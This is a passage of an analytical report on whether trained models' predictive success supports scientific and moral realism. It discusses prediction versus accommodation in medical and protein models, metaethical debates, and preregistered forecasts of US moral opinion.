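They trained their lymph node network, a standard image classifier, on up to 32,000 small images from one Dutch hospital. They tested it on held-back slides from the same hospital and on all 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. They measured the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen cancerous image a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC, averaged over five training runs, was 0.98 for the first hospital and 0.94 for the second.

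They infer that the network learned some patterns peculiar to the first hospital's slides and others that mark cancer in both hospitals. New images from the first hospital contain both sorts of pattern, so correct outputs for them are pure accommodations. Images from the second hospital contain the cancer patterns and staining patterns absent from the training data, but not the patterns peculiar to the first hospital, so correct outputs for them are part accommodation and part prediction. A pure prediction would require an image that shared no patterns with the training data, and the network could classify such an image correctly only by luck.

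Pizzochero and Ratti also devised a prediction score to place each output between the two extremes. The network converts every image into a list of 512 numbers, which they scale to length 1. The score is

(average distance from the new input to its k nearest training inputs) / √2.

A score of 0 means the new input coincides with training inputs, and 1 means it is as far from them as possible. With k = 10, correct outputs for the second hospital had a median score of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for incorrect outputs. Nine in ten correct outputs scored below 0.21, and none scored above 0.36. Among correct outputs, the network's confidence fell as the score rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85 at k = 100. So the network was least reliable and least confident on the inputs farthest from its training data, where a success would have looked most like a prediction.

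A small network trained on one hospital's slides might be unrepresentative, so Pizzochero and Ratti repeated the measurement on ESM-2, a model with 650 million parameters that Meta trained on protein sequences. They chose 300 proteins whose database entries date from 2026, about five years after the training data ended, and hid 15% of the amino acids in each. The model predicted 5,583 of the hidden amino acids correctly. The median score for these predictions was 0.17 at k = 10, and the highest was 0.43. They compared the proteins with a sample of 10,000 training sequences, and using the full training set could only have lowered the scores. Most new entries in the database are related to old ones, so a protein added after training can still resemble sequences the model was trained on.

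The results clearly show that these models succeed mostly on inputs they treat as familiar, but it is less clear that the inputs were familiar to begin with. Training pushes images with the same label closer together inside the network, so a network that has learned to ignore staining will place the second hospital's cancers among the first hospital's. A low score may then result from good generalization. Pizzochero and Ratti's own figures give reason to suspect this. As k rises from 1 to 1,000, the median score for correct outputs goes from 0.10 to 0.18 in the first hospital and from 0.10 to 0.19 in the second. The score barely separates outputs they regard as pure accommodations from outputs they regard as mixed. They take this closeness as further evidence that the second hospital's outputs are mostly accommodation.

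The invented probe from earlier gives an extreme case. The theft sentence had the hidden state (−1, 1) and the crowded hen shed had (−0.5, 0.5). Scaled to length 1, both become roughly (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between them is 0, so with k = 1 the hen shed's prediction score is also 0, and a correct verdict on it would count as pure accommodation. The score is 0 because the model already represents both in the same direction, even though critics and defenders of factory farming disagree about whether the shed belongs with the theft.

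### A dilemma for the argument

Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that defenders of the no-miracles argument for AI face a dilemma. If success requires novel predictions in the strict sense, even accurate models almost never succeed, so the first premise is false. If any correct output on an unseen input counts as success, a network that has learned only one hospital's staining habits would also succeed, and that would not show that it represents cancer. Defenders could count only successes that survive a real change in the data, such as the move to the second hospital. But those are still mostly accommodations, so training already explains them.

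The strict standard seems too demanding. If only lucky guesses can be pure predictions, it is unsurprising that models make none worth having, and no realist wanted to infer truth from lucky guesses. Pizzochero and Ratti adapt their definitions from White's, but their criterion of shared patterns goes well beyond White's definitions. They acknowledge that many outputs of trained models would count as novel on the usual accounts, including Zahar's.

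Their objection to the relaxed standard is also weaker than it seems. Training on the first hospital's slides explains why the network does well there, but it explains the success in the second hospital only if we add that the network picked up patterns of cancer that appear in both. That is very close to what Rowbottom and his colleagues wanted to infer. Pizzochero and Ratti agree that we can be more confident in a model that stays correct when the data change, because this suggests that it has found the right patterns. They object mainly to calling the success a novel prediction and to the idea that it would otherwise be a miracle.

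They also consider whether their criterion would turn the great predictions of physics into accommodations. General relativity's prediction about starlight depends on regularities in gravity that were already present in data available to Einstein. They reply that Einstein's choice of theory was also constrained by principles specific to physics, such as the equivalence principle, roughly the claim that the effects of gravity in a small region are indistinguishable from those of acceleration. Part of what the theory implies about starlight rests on these principles, and that part counts as prediction. The constraints on a trained model are generic, so its outputs rest almost entirely on patterns from its data.

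This is convincing for the tissue network, whose design would have worked equally well for telling cats from dogs. The contrast is less sharp in other cases. Einstein's principle was connected to data, since physicists had long observed that bodies of different materials fall at the same rate. And AlphaFold 2's designers built in geometrical constraints that any physically possible structure must satisfy, and the knowledge that evolutionarily related proteins fold in similar ways. By Pizzochero and Ratti's own reasoning, some of AlphaFold 2's success should count as prediction.

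Language models raise a further difficulty, because their training data contain principles as well as cases. If a model read in training that suffering matters no matter who suffers, and then condemns the hen shed, its verdict looks like an accommodation. Yet if a person learned the same principle from a book and worked out for herself what it implies about hens, we would credit her with a new conclusion. Whether a model deserves similar credit depends on how it reached the verdict. Researchers might find that out by tracing the steps inside the model, but not by measuring how much the hen shed case differs from the theft cases.

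### What would the moral feature be accurate about?

Even if defenders of the argument won all these disputes, they would have shown only that a successful model probably represents its target accurately. The tissue network's target is cancer, which a laboratory can test for, but the available standard for a moral feature is human judgment.

Landau and Keren discuss a general version of this problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Seeing a dog causes a certain pattern of activity in someone's brain, and so does seeing a horse in poor light. The correlation between the activity and its causes isn't enough to show that the activity represents dogs rather than "dogs or horses in poor light". Similarly, a moral feature may respond both to acts that are wrong and to acts that people call wrong. In ordinary text these overlap so much that the feature's activity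 would look nearly the same whichever of the two it represented.

One influential response is that what a state represents depends on its function. Landau and Keren think this approach could extend to AI systems, whose internal states can acquire functions through training. But a language model's training rewards it for matching what people write and approve of. If function determines what a moral feature represents, human judgment is the more natural candidate.

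If a test of 100 moral cases treats the majority's verdict as the correct answer, and the majority is wrong about 10 of them, a feature that tracks majority opinion perfectly will score 100, while one that tracks right and wrong perfectly will score 90. A top score is therefore evidence that the feature is not the one the realist hopes to find. In the original argument's terms, P(S | not T) is no longer low, because the main rival explanation, that the feature tracks majority opinion, makes success more likely than T does. Dawid and Hartmann's repair doesn't help here, because each success on this test is only an agreement with the majority.

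Pizzochero and Ratti accept that a trained model can be novel even without novel predictions. It might connect inputs to outputs where no theory had, offer a rival to an existing theory, or do the same job more reliably. A moral feature could offer a rival to existing moral theories, since it might sort actions by patterns that no philosopher has proposed. But to call it more reliable, someone would again have to say which verdicts are correct.

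If a researcher knew which 10 cases the majority gets wrong, she could drop them. Both features would then score 90 out of 90, which wouldn't change the odds between them. To shift the odds toward the feature that tracks right and wrong, she would need a test on which the two features give different answers, and a way to score it without asking people what they think is right.

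## What could a moral concept predict besides moral judgments?

Factory workers can go on strike, fall ill or stop caring about the job, whatever anyone thinks of the factory's ethics. If wrongness has effects like these, a researcher could test a moral feature by checking how well it predicts strikes or sick days, without asking people what they think is right. Whether wrongness has any effects depends on what moral facts are, which philosophers dispute.

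### Harman's challenge and Sturgeon's reply

A physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, argues that this thought is evidence for the physicist's theory only because the best explanation of it includes a real proton. The thought would not be evidence for the theory if the physicist's training and expectations explained it equally well.

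Suppose you see some children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight, and you think, "That's wrong." To explain your thought, we need to mention the children, the gasoline, the cat and your moral sensibility, but we don't seem to need to assume that the act really is wrong. Harman considers whether the children did it *because* it was wrong, but replies that their believing it was wrong would explain that. The comparison with mathematics doesn't help the realist much either, because physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, even though numbers can't be observed, but never seem to need moral principles for that.

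In a handout for a Harvard University (2022) course, the lecturer concludes that Harman's crucial claim must be broader than it first appears. A moral fact could meet the challenge by explaining something other than a moral judgment, so Harman has to deny that moral facts are needed to explain any non-moral fact. If he is right, and a forecaster already knows all the non-moral facts about a situation, including the psychology of everyone in it, telling her which acts are wrong won't improve any of her forecasts.

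Nicholas Sturgeon replied with a test, described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009). If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would still have occurred had the assumption been false, and we could have explained it just as well. Sturgeon thinks moral assumptions are often relevant, because, for example, Hitler would not have ordered the exterminations if he had not been morally depraved. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) gives a similar reply to the cat example. For the children's act not to be wrong, it would have to be something other than gratuitous cruelty, and then you would not have judged it wrong.

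Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) describes how the two sides also disagree about Midshipman Woodworth, a naval officer who let down the people he was supposed to help. Harman thinks Woodworth's vanity, indecision and indifference explain everything he did, and that calling him a bad person explains nothing more. Sturgeon answers that these traits are what made him a bad person.

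Sturgeon's test can be too generous. If the barometer had not fallen this morning, there would have been no storm this afternoon, yet the barometer didn't cause the storm. A barometer can still forecast storms, though. Similarly, even if wrongness causes nothing, a feature that tracks it could predict the effects of cruelty, because cruelty and wrongness go together. Harman could accept that such a prediction succeeded and explain the success by the cruelty alone. Sturgeon also assumes, for the sake of argument, that there are moral facts, so his test can't persuade someone who doubts that there are any. *Moral explanation* (Majors, 2007) surveys the test's limitations.

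### If moral facts have effects

Among philosophers, moral naturalists have the most reason to expect a moral feature to predict events. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, starts from things that satisfy important human needs, such as health, friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life and the enjoyment of art. Boyd thinks these goods, in moderation, support one another, and that mutual respect, democracy and education help hold them together. He calls this arrangement homeostatic, like the processes that keep body temperature steady. For Boyd, moral goodness is this cluster of goods together with whatever sustains it, and an action is good to the extent that it fosters these things.

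A feature that tracked this cluster could predict which goods occur together. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on verdicts about how individuals treat one another and then uses it to score villages. The high-scoring villages should have better health, more friendships and more cooperation, and should recover all three more quickly after a bad harvest. The forecast could fail if more of one good usually meant less of the others, because there would then be no cluster to track. Boyd accepts that the account depends on optimistic and controversial claims about people. Wealth could also explain a successful forecast, since richer villages might do better on every measure.

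Boyd also makes a prediction about hard cases. In real life the goods mostly occur together, so moral theories that weigh them differently still agree. In contrived cases the goods do not occur together, and sometimes no answer is correct. A feature that tracked goodness should therefore give clear readings on most real cases and ambiguous ones on some of the stranger trolley problems. Its readings could also be ambiguous merely because its training included few such cases.

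Boyd argues that human needs partly control how people use the word "good", even when class interests or religious errors distort their opinions. The doctrine of the divine right of kings served kings, but Boyd thinks it could persuade people only because talk of rights usually had some connection with ordinary people's needs. If Boyd is right, text full of mistaken moral opinions could still carry information about goodness, and a model's moral features could track more than opinion.

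*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) begins with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveler, feels ill because he is dehydrated. He craves milk, which makes him feel worse, but he needs clear liquids. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is roughly what he would want himself to seek if he fully understood his situation. What is good for him helps predict how he will feel after a drink, whatever he believes about milk, and can also change what he wants. Lonnie happens to buy some 7-Up, feels better, and after a few more trips learns to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without knowing why.

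Railton extends this idea to societies. He defines what is morally right as what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. A society that neglects some group's interests builds up a potential for unrest, which puts pressure on it to take those interests into account. Railton compares this with a roof that collapses under snow. We can explain the collapse by saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker, and this "ought" is informative because thin rafters fail.

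The most useful test case for a moral feature is a society that neglects some of its members, although all of them believe it is just. Railton expects alienation, low morale and weakening authority to appear there before anyone's moral opinion changes. A feature that tracked rightness in Railton's sense would predict these problems, but one that tracked opinion would not. A researcher could check which forecast was correct without asking anyone a moral question.

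Railton acknowledges that the mechanism has limits. People may be too scattered, weak or frightened to protest, or may have learned not to want what is good for them. Children and future generations can't organize, so any pressure on their behalf has to come from people who care about them. The same is true of hens, so the wrongness of the crowded shed would predict unrest only if people protested on the hens' behalf.

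Luco (2019), in *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*, argues that moral facts plausibly caused some progressive social changes. His examples of apparent progress include the abolition of slavery and the rise of gender equality. He identifies moral facts with natural facts about what impartially promotes well-being among people who face a social dilemma, a situation in which each does better by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. According to Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Luco thinks that moral thinking evolved because it helped people cooperate and that it works by judging what impartially promotes well-being. If so, a moral feature might help predict which institutions people will reform. But Luco claims only that moral facts cause *some* progressive changes, so a few forecasts would do little to test his view, whether they succeeded or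 failed.

### If the target is a better-informed judgment

On some views, moral truths depend on judgments people would make under better conditions. *Realism Moral* (2014) mentions proposals that identify value with what an impartial spectator would approve of, or with what people would still prefer if they had full information. Constructivists typically appeal to a procedure, such as an agreement people would reach if none of them knew their position in society.

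Researchers can't survey an ideal observer, but they can bring real people a little closer to being one by giving them more of the relevant facts. Suppose most people find the crowded hen shed acceptable, while the probe classes it as wrong. A researcher could show them how the hens live, tell them how much roomier sheds would add to the price of eggs, and ask again. If the feature tracks what better-informed people would think, more of them should now judge the shed wrong. Such a shift would be some evidence that it does, though a film of suffering hens may change minds through disgust as well as information. The order of the facts may matter too. Railton says that we can work out what someone would want with full information by adding facts a few at a time only if the order makes no difference. If people who hear about the price first reach a different verdict from those who see the hens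 first, there may be no single ideal judgment for the feature to predict.

Some theories also predict how people will come to accept fair rules. Arvan describes David Gauthier's view that rational people accept such rules as a bargain, because unrestrained markets impose costs like pollution on them. Arvan's own theory relies instead on people's deep uncertainty about their future and on the disasters that often follow when they break social norms. Arvan argues that evidence about which process actually occurs could support one theory over another. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes constructivism as a form of anti-realism, while Arvan calls theories like these realist, but the label makes no difference to the forecasts.)

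### If moral facts have no effects, or do not exist

Non-naturalist realists hold that moral facts are neither natural nor supernatural, and many think these facts cause nothing. A feature that tracked them could still predict events, because injustice comes with natural conditions that do have effects. But the predictions would succeed just as often if the moral facts didn't exist and everything else stayed the same. Arvan makes this point about the historical trend toward liberal values, arguing that the trend is not evidence for non-natural moral facts if self-interest and empathy can explain it.

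A non-naturalist can reply that Harman set the wrong standard. We believe that 5 + 7 = 12 without needing the sum to predict strikes, and moral claims may likewise need arguments more than forecasts. *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?* (2000) discusses whether moral facts have to meet Harman's requirement. On this view, predictive success is irrelevant, and a moral feature with no predictive record could still be right in every case. Majors thinks non-naturalists should at least remain open to the possibility that moral properties have effects.

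Expressivists hold that moral judgments only express feelings or attitudes. On this view, expecting a moral judgment to explain an observation misunderstands what such judgments are for. Harman compares it to expecting an explanation from "Alas!" But the attitudes themselves still have effects. People who disapprove of a company may boycott it, resign from it or vote to regulate it, and a feature that tracked their disapproval could help predict these actions.

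Error theorists hold that moral claims are never true. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, J. L. Mackie held that a false belief in objective values is built into our moral concepts. But people's beliefs can predict their behavior very well even when those beliefs are false. An atheist can use people's beliefs about God to forecast how many will go to church at Easter, and an error theorist can use people's beliefs about justice to forecast a protest.

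### Forecasting unrest from injustice

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a few hundred verdicts about individual cases. In one, a foreman docks a man's pay for being ill, and the label is "unjust". In another, a teacher gives the same mark to two equally good essays, and the label is "just". The researcher then uses the probe to score neutral descriptions of 200 mines, prisons, schools and garment factories. Each description covers the rules, conditions and penalties for leaving, but leaves out complaints and words like "harsh". The probe classifies 100 institutions as unjust and 100 as just. Over the next two years, there is a strike, riot or mass walkout at 38 of the institutions classified as unjust and 14 of those classified as just.

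The result is novel in a useful sense because nobody trained the probe on unrest and the events had not happened yet. However, the model may have learned from historians' writing, which often calls a regime unjust while describing a revolt against it, so its concept of injustice may already include signs of coming unrest. Even without this complication, philosophers would interpret the success differently.

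| Position | What the score could predict | What success would support |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd | Where health, friendship and cooperation decline together | These goods form a real cluster |
| Railton | Unrest where rules neglect some people's interests | Neglect creates pressure for change |
| Luco | Which institutions people will reform | Moral facts help cause some reforms |
| Ideal-observer and constructivist views | What people would say about an institution under better conditions | The feature tracks those judgments |
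| Non-naturalist realism | Events that accompany injustice | Usually nothing about moral facts |
| Expressivism | What people do out of disapproval | The feature tracks attitudes |
| Error theory | What people do because they believe something is unjust | The feature tracks beliefs, though they are untrue |

An obvious rival explanation is that the feature tracks grievance, meaning people's belief that an institution treats them unfairly. Suppose the researcher surveyed people at every institution at the start of the two years and divided the institutions into those with high and low grievance. The number with unrest might look like this:

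| | Scored unjust | Scored just |
|---|---|---|
| High grievance | 35 of 70 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Low grievance | 3 of 30 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Total | 38 of 100 (38%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

Once we know how aggrieved people are, the injustice score adds nothing to the forecast. Injustice could still have caused the unrest, because we would expect this result if injustice leads to strikes only by making people feel aggrieved. Similarly, if a virus causes riots only by causing food shortages, then once we know about the shortages, knowing about the virus doesn't help us forecast riots, even though the virus caused them.

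Railton's account suggests looking more closely at the 30 institutions that the probe scored as unjust but where grievance was low. If 9 of them had unrest instead of 3, their rate would be 30%, three times that of the low-grievance institutions scored as just. The feature would then be picking up something that people's stated moral beliefs didn't reflect, perhaps neglect of their interests or something simpler, such as exhausting hours.

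Unrest is also an unreliable sign of injustice. The most unjust institutions may have the least unrest because they have the most guards. Railton notes that plantation slavery in the Americas lasted for hundreds of years. A reviewer of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays by Joshua Cohen* worries that an institution's injustice may be almost no help in predicting its chances of survival. The researcher could allow for repression, but if she did so only after the forecasts failed, the adjustment would be ad hoc. It would be better to predict in advance that quiet institutions with bad scores will see unrest when the guards leave.

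People also revolt to defend unjust privileges. When American courts ordered schools to admit Black students, white mobs rioted. The rioters felt deeply wronged, but the courts had done them no injustice. A feature that tracked injustice would miss such riots, which a feature that tracked grievance would help forecast. So the feature that best forecasts unrest is probably not the one that best detects injustice.

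Suppose the researcher deals with all this and finds that the feature predicts unrest because it tracks neglect of people's interests. A critic like Harman will say that neglect is a descriptive property and that calling it unjust adds nothing. The naturalist can reply, as Sturgeon did about Woodworth, that neglecting people's interests in this way is what makes the institution unjust. Railton points out that chemists did not abolish valence, an atom's capacity to form bonds, when they explained it in terms of atomic structure. The variety of cases also helps the naturalist. A mine that traps workers in debt has little in common physically with a school that beats its slower pupils. If a probe trained on docked wages and unfair marks identifies both, the simplest explanation may be that the cases share a single property, and that people were already responding to it when they judged them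 individually.

This reply makes it reasonable to say that a successful feature *could* be tracking injustice, but the forecasts don't show that neglect and injustice are the same thing. Railton admits that historical evidence this general can't separate closely related theories of rightness, such as one that requires maximizing the total satisfaction of interests and one on which its distribution also matters. Arvan similarly argues against Luco that facts about what promotes well-being don't by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. A mine owner could accept every figure in the study, agree that neglecting the miners leads to strikes, and conclude only that the mine needs more guards. Showing that the owner is wrong about justice, and not just about how to run a mine, would take a moral argument.

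## Can changes in public moral opinion be forecast?

Moral arguments may also move public opinion in a predictable direction. In 2015 Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed moral argument theory, which holds that an opinion gains supporters over time if people can defend it with kinds of argument that nearly everyone accepts. Their research group has since used the theory to forecast American opinion on about a hundred moral issues. Whether these forecasts bear on moral truth is a separate question. They are made with questionnaires and simple arithmetic, so a learned moral feature meant to anticipate moral change would have to predict opinion at least as accurately.

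### Moral argument theory

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, set out the theory's four assumptions:

1. In daily life, people come across arguments for different moral opinions, from other people or in the media.
2. Arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty matter to both liberals and conservatives. Other kinds, such as arguments about authority and purity, matter only to conservatives.
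3. People generally agree about which kinds of argument can justify which opinion.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument that matters to them.

Supporters of same-sex marriage usually appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents usually appeal to purity and authority. A liberal who hears both sides is therefore more likely to move toward support than away from it, but a conservative might move either way.

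Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, describe a mathematical version. Call the opinion with the better arguments the advantaged one. Let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold it, q the liberal share of the population, and a the size of the advantage, from 0 to 1. In each time step, a person hears an argument for someone else's opinion with probability d. If the two disagree, a conservative switches with probability s in either direction. A liberal switches to the advantaged opinion with probability s, but away from it with probability only (1 − a)s. If both groups start with the same share x, the liberal share first grows by

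d × s × a × x(1 − x),

and at every step the conservative share changes by

d × s × q × (l − c).

Suppose half of each group holds the opinion, half the population is liberal, a is 0.4 and d × s is 0.1. In the first step, the liberal share rises from 50% to 51% and the conservative share doesn't change. In the second step, the conservative share rises by 0.05 percentage points. Conservatives follow in this model only because the advantaged opinion becomes more common among the people they hear than among conservatives.

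The fourth assumption needed better evidence, because earlier experiments on persuasion had given mixed results. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, asked 375 Americans about nine issues before and after they read short arguments. One argument for banning pornography was that the business exploits women and puts them at risk of abuse. Another was that pornography is indecent and promotes sinful behavior. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and tradition persuaded only conservatives. The theory depends on this asymmetry, though an experiment can't measure how often people meet such arguments in ordinary life.

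Some indirect evidence comes from ordinary life. If discussion drives the change, liberals who often talk about politics should hold advantaged opinions more often than liberals who rarely do, while how often conservatives talk about politics should make little difference to their opinions. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions*, found this pattern in two large American surveys. But the pattern may also arise because strongly committed liberals talk about politics more.

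### From arguments to a forecast

An opinion's argument advantage is how much better the widely accepted kinds of argument support it than they support its opposite. To measure it, researchers ask participants a question, such as whether they favor the death penalty for murder. Participants then read a list of generic arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly" or "someone is physically harmed", and tick those that justify their own answer. Next, they tick those they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer.

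Eriksson and colleagues give an example with four accepted kinds of argument: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If a participant thinks harm and fairness support "yes" and only liberty supports "no", the score for "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The argument advantage is the average score across about a hundred participants, and can range from −1 to 1.

To turn this into a forecast, Strimling and colleagues convert the share of people who hold an opinion, y, into its logit, log(y/(1 − y)). Working in logits keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%. They assume that the logit drifts at a constant rate c that depends on the argument advantage (AA):

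logit(y after time τ) = logit(y now) + cτ, where c = α + β × AA.

They estimated α and β from the past trends of 97 opinions and got α = 0.00 and β = 0.24. An argument advantage of 0.25 therefore gives a drift of 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06. If the unit of time is a year, an opinion that 40% of people held in 2018 should reach 44% in 2021 and 58% in 2030. An opinion that started at 90% with the same advantage would gain only about 1.5 points by 2021.

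They compared these forecasts with two others. The "no change" forecast repeats the last survey result. Trend projection uses the same drift formula but estimates a separate rate, c, for each opinion from its history. The argument method fits only α and β, so overfitting past trends is less of a worry, but it also needs a questionnaire score for each opinion.

### Explaining past changes

The group first tested the theory on past changes, in a 2019 study of 74 moral issues over 44 years of American polling. Jansson and Strimling report that support from the widely accepted kinds of argument explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinions changed, and that the other kinds explained little.

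*Opinion Trends on Moral Issues* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) extended the test to the United Kingdom. On 27 issues with polling in both countries, opinion had changed in almost the same way over half a century. The theory implies this if the arguments are the same in both countries, but any other shared influence, such as declining religious belief, would also produce similar changes.

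In their 2025 global study of 33 issues in 94 societies, Strimling and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between argument advantage and the rate at which opinion changed. The theory failed conspicuously on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. The widely accepted arguments favor equal rights, with an advantage of 0.47, but support for equal rights fell. The researchers suggest that growing migration raised concerns about its social and economic effects, which the theory leaves out.

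They also computed an advantage from arguments about authority, loyalty and purity, and its correlation with change was −0.65. They take this to confirm that harm, fairness and liberty drive the change. But the two correlations are almost equally strong, so the figures fit just as well if people are turning away from authority and tradition for some other reason, such as growing prosperity.

### The forecast for 2021

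The 2022 study went further by forecasting survey results that the researchers had not seen. They preregistered forecasts for 102 opinions in the next General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, by publicly fixing the forecasts and the standard for success in advance. The method would succeed if its forecasts were closer to the results than a forecast of no change.

The pandemic complicated the test. The survey organization delayed the 2020 survey, which ran from December 2020 to May 2021, so the researchers extended the drift from two years to three. The organization also replaced face-to-face interviews with an online questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Separately, Strimling and colleagues corrected the model's parameter values, which shifted all the forecasts slightly.

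Of the 102 opinions, 60 appeared in the survey. The table gives the mean squared error, found by squaring each miss in percentage points and averaging the squares. It also includes the researchers' earlier check, in which they used older data to "forecast" 63 opinions in 2018.

| Period | Opinions | Argument advantage | No change | Trend projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | 63 | 19.9 | 44.9 | 27.8 |
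| 2012 to 2018 | 63 | 25.1 | 44.7 | 27.8 |
| 2014 to 2018 | 63 | 15.5 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 63 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| 2018 to 2021 | 60 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 29.7 |
| 2018 to 2021, after exclusions | 46 | 15.7 | 21.3 | 18.3 |

In the preregistered comparison, the method narrowly beat "no change" but only matched trend projection. Its typical error, after taking square roots, was about 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for "no change". The improvement on two questions, about spanking children and legalizing cannabis, equals more than a third of the net improvement. The researchers had said in advance that they didn't expect to detect an advantage over trend projection in so short a time.

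They also reported two measures outside the preregistered test. The argument method correctly predicted the direction of change for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for trend projection. It explained 13% of the variance in the size of the changes, compared with 11% for trend projection.

Then they looked at where the forecasts had gone wrong. After the 2018 survey, a police officer had murdered George Floyd, setting off nationwide protests, and a mob had attacked the Capitol in January 2021, while the new survey was under way. The researchers removed 14 questions related to these events, on police violence, society's treatment of African Americans, and free speech for racists and for advocates of military rule. Without these questions, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 76% of the time and explained 39% of the variance, compared with 61% and 15% for trend projection.

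The researchers did not preregister this exclusion. They had a reasonable motive for it, since weekly polling had separately shown that opinion about the police shifted after Floyd's death. But trend projection had been more accurate than the argument method on all four excluded themes, so removing them was bound to help the argument method in that comparison. The researchers also looked for events that could explain the misses but not for events that could explain the hits.

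If each direction were a coin toss and the 60 questions were independent, the probability of getting at least 41 (68%) right would be about 0.003. But the questions are not independent. Someone who becomes more accepting of abortion in one situation will probably become more accepting of it in others, so a single change of mind can affect the answers to several questions. The researchers sorted the 60 questions into 21 themes. If the themes were the independent units, about the same success rate would mean 14 correct out of 21, and the probability of doing at least that well by chance would be about 0.09. Both probabilities were calculated for this report and do not come from the study.

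In the published results for each theme, the argument method had a smaller error than a forecast of "no change" on 15 of the 21 themes. If the themes were independent and equally likely to move either way, this would happen by chance at most about 4% of the time. The method had a smaller error than trend projection on 11 themes and a larger error on 10.

Even the themes may not be independent, because the way people took the survey changed. If the 17% who responded online were more liberal than the people who used to agree to interviews, opinion would seem to become more liberal on many themes at once. The argument method would then seem to have predicted changes in opinion that were actually caused by a change in the sample.

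### How novel was the success?

The 2021 result does well on timing because the researchers registered their forecasts before anyone could see the survey data. It does less well on boldness. Baldassarri and Park had already found in *Was There a Culture War* that both Democrats and Republicans were adopting more progressive views on moral issues, though at different speeds. Argument advantage is also an extremely good predictor of which opinions liberals favor. A forecaster who knew nothing about arguments could therefore have made mostly the same directional forecasts by predicting that every opinion would move in the liberal direction.

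Those forecasts are not novel by Musgrave's criterion, because a simpler rival rule implies them too. The study compared the method with "no change" and with each opinion's own trend, but not with this rule. The rule doesn't explain why some opinions move faster than others, so the theory's success in predicting speed is better evidence for it, but that success was slight in the full 2021 test.

The argument scores may also reflect the changes they are supposed to explain, because the people who supplied them had lived through those changes. Someone who has watched support for same-sex marriage grow for twenty years has heard its supporters talk about fairness many times, and may tick "fairness" partly because that side has been winning. This would be a particular problem for the "forecasts" of 2018 from 2010, since the researchers collected the scores years after 2010.

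One reply is that people with very different views give nearly the same scores. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. American liberals and conservatives reached 0.93. Random differences between samples would have limited the figure to 0.94 even if the two groups agreed perfectly. Americans on opposite sides of an issue reached 0.82 out of a possible 0.85. Opponents in Brazil agreed less, at 0.53 out of a possible 0.72.

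These results suggest that Americans don't just attribute the better arguments to their own side. Knowledge of the trend could still influence their judgments, because people on both sides can know which position is gaining support. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

Immigrant rights are some evidence against the worry. If participants simply credited the winning side with the better arguments, immigrant rights should have scored badly, since support for them was falling. They had one of the highest scores in the study. A single issue can't settle the matter, but researchers could investigate it by asking a separate group to guess which way each opinion is moving. If argument advantage still predicted change after they allowed for the guesses, knowledge of the trend would not be the whole explanation.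 They could also score the arguments in newspapers from the 1970s, or make forecasts about issues too new to have a trend. (A language model asked to score the arguments would raise the same worry, since it may have read about the later changes.)

### Forecasts still to be scored

The 2022 study also published forecasts for every second year up to 2030. NORC, the research organization that runs the survey, released the 2024 data in June 2025 (NORC, 2025), but no one seems to have published a scoring of the forecasts for 2022 or 2024. A Swedish policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies, where Strimling works, recommends the method to governments and marketers but gives only the 2021 results.

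Other polling suggests the theory faces a hard test. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest argument advantage in the global study and rose quickly for decades. But Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 62% in May 2026. The share fell by 21 points among Republicans, to 35%, but barely changed among Democrats, at 81%.

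The mathematical model cannot produce this pattern. In its equation, conservative support for an advantaged opinion can fall only if it is higher than liberal support. If Republicans roughly represent conservatives and Democrats liberals, Republican acceptance should have kept rising. Gallup links the decline to a campaign by conservative leaders against diversity programs, and Strimling and colleagues could reasonably treat that campaign as outside their theory. They expect the effects of such events to fade while the effects of arguments accumulate. Four years of decline don't refute that, but if Republican acceptance is still below its 2022 level in 2030, it will be hard to claim that arguments were the stronger force.

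## Could a model trained only on old texts anticipate later moral views?

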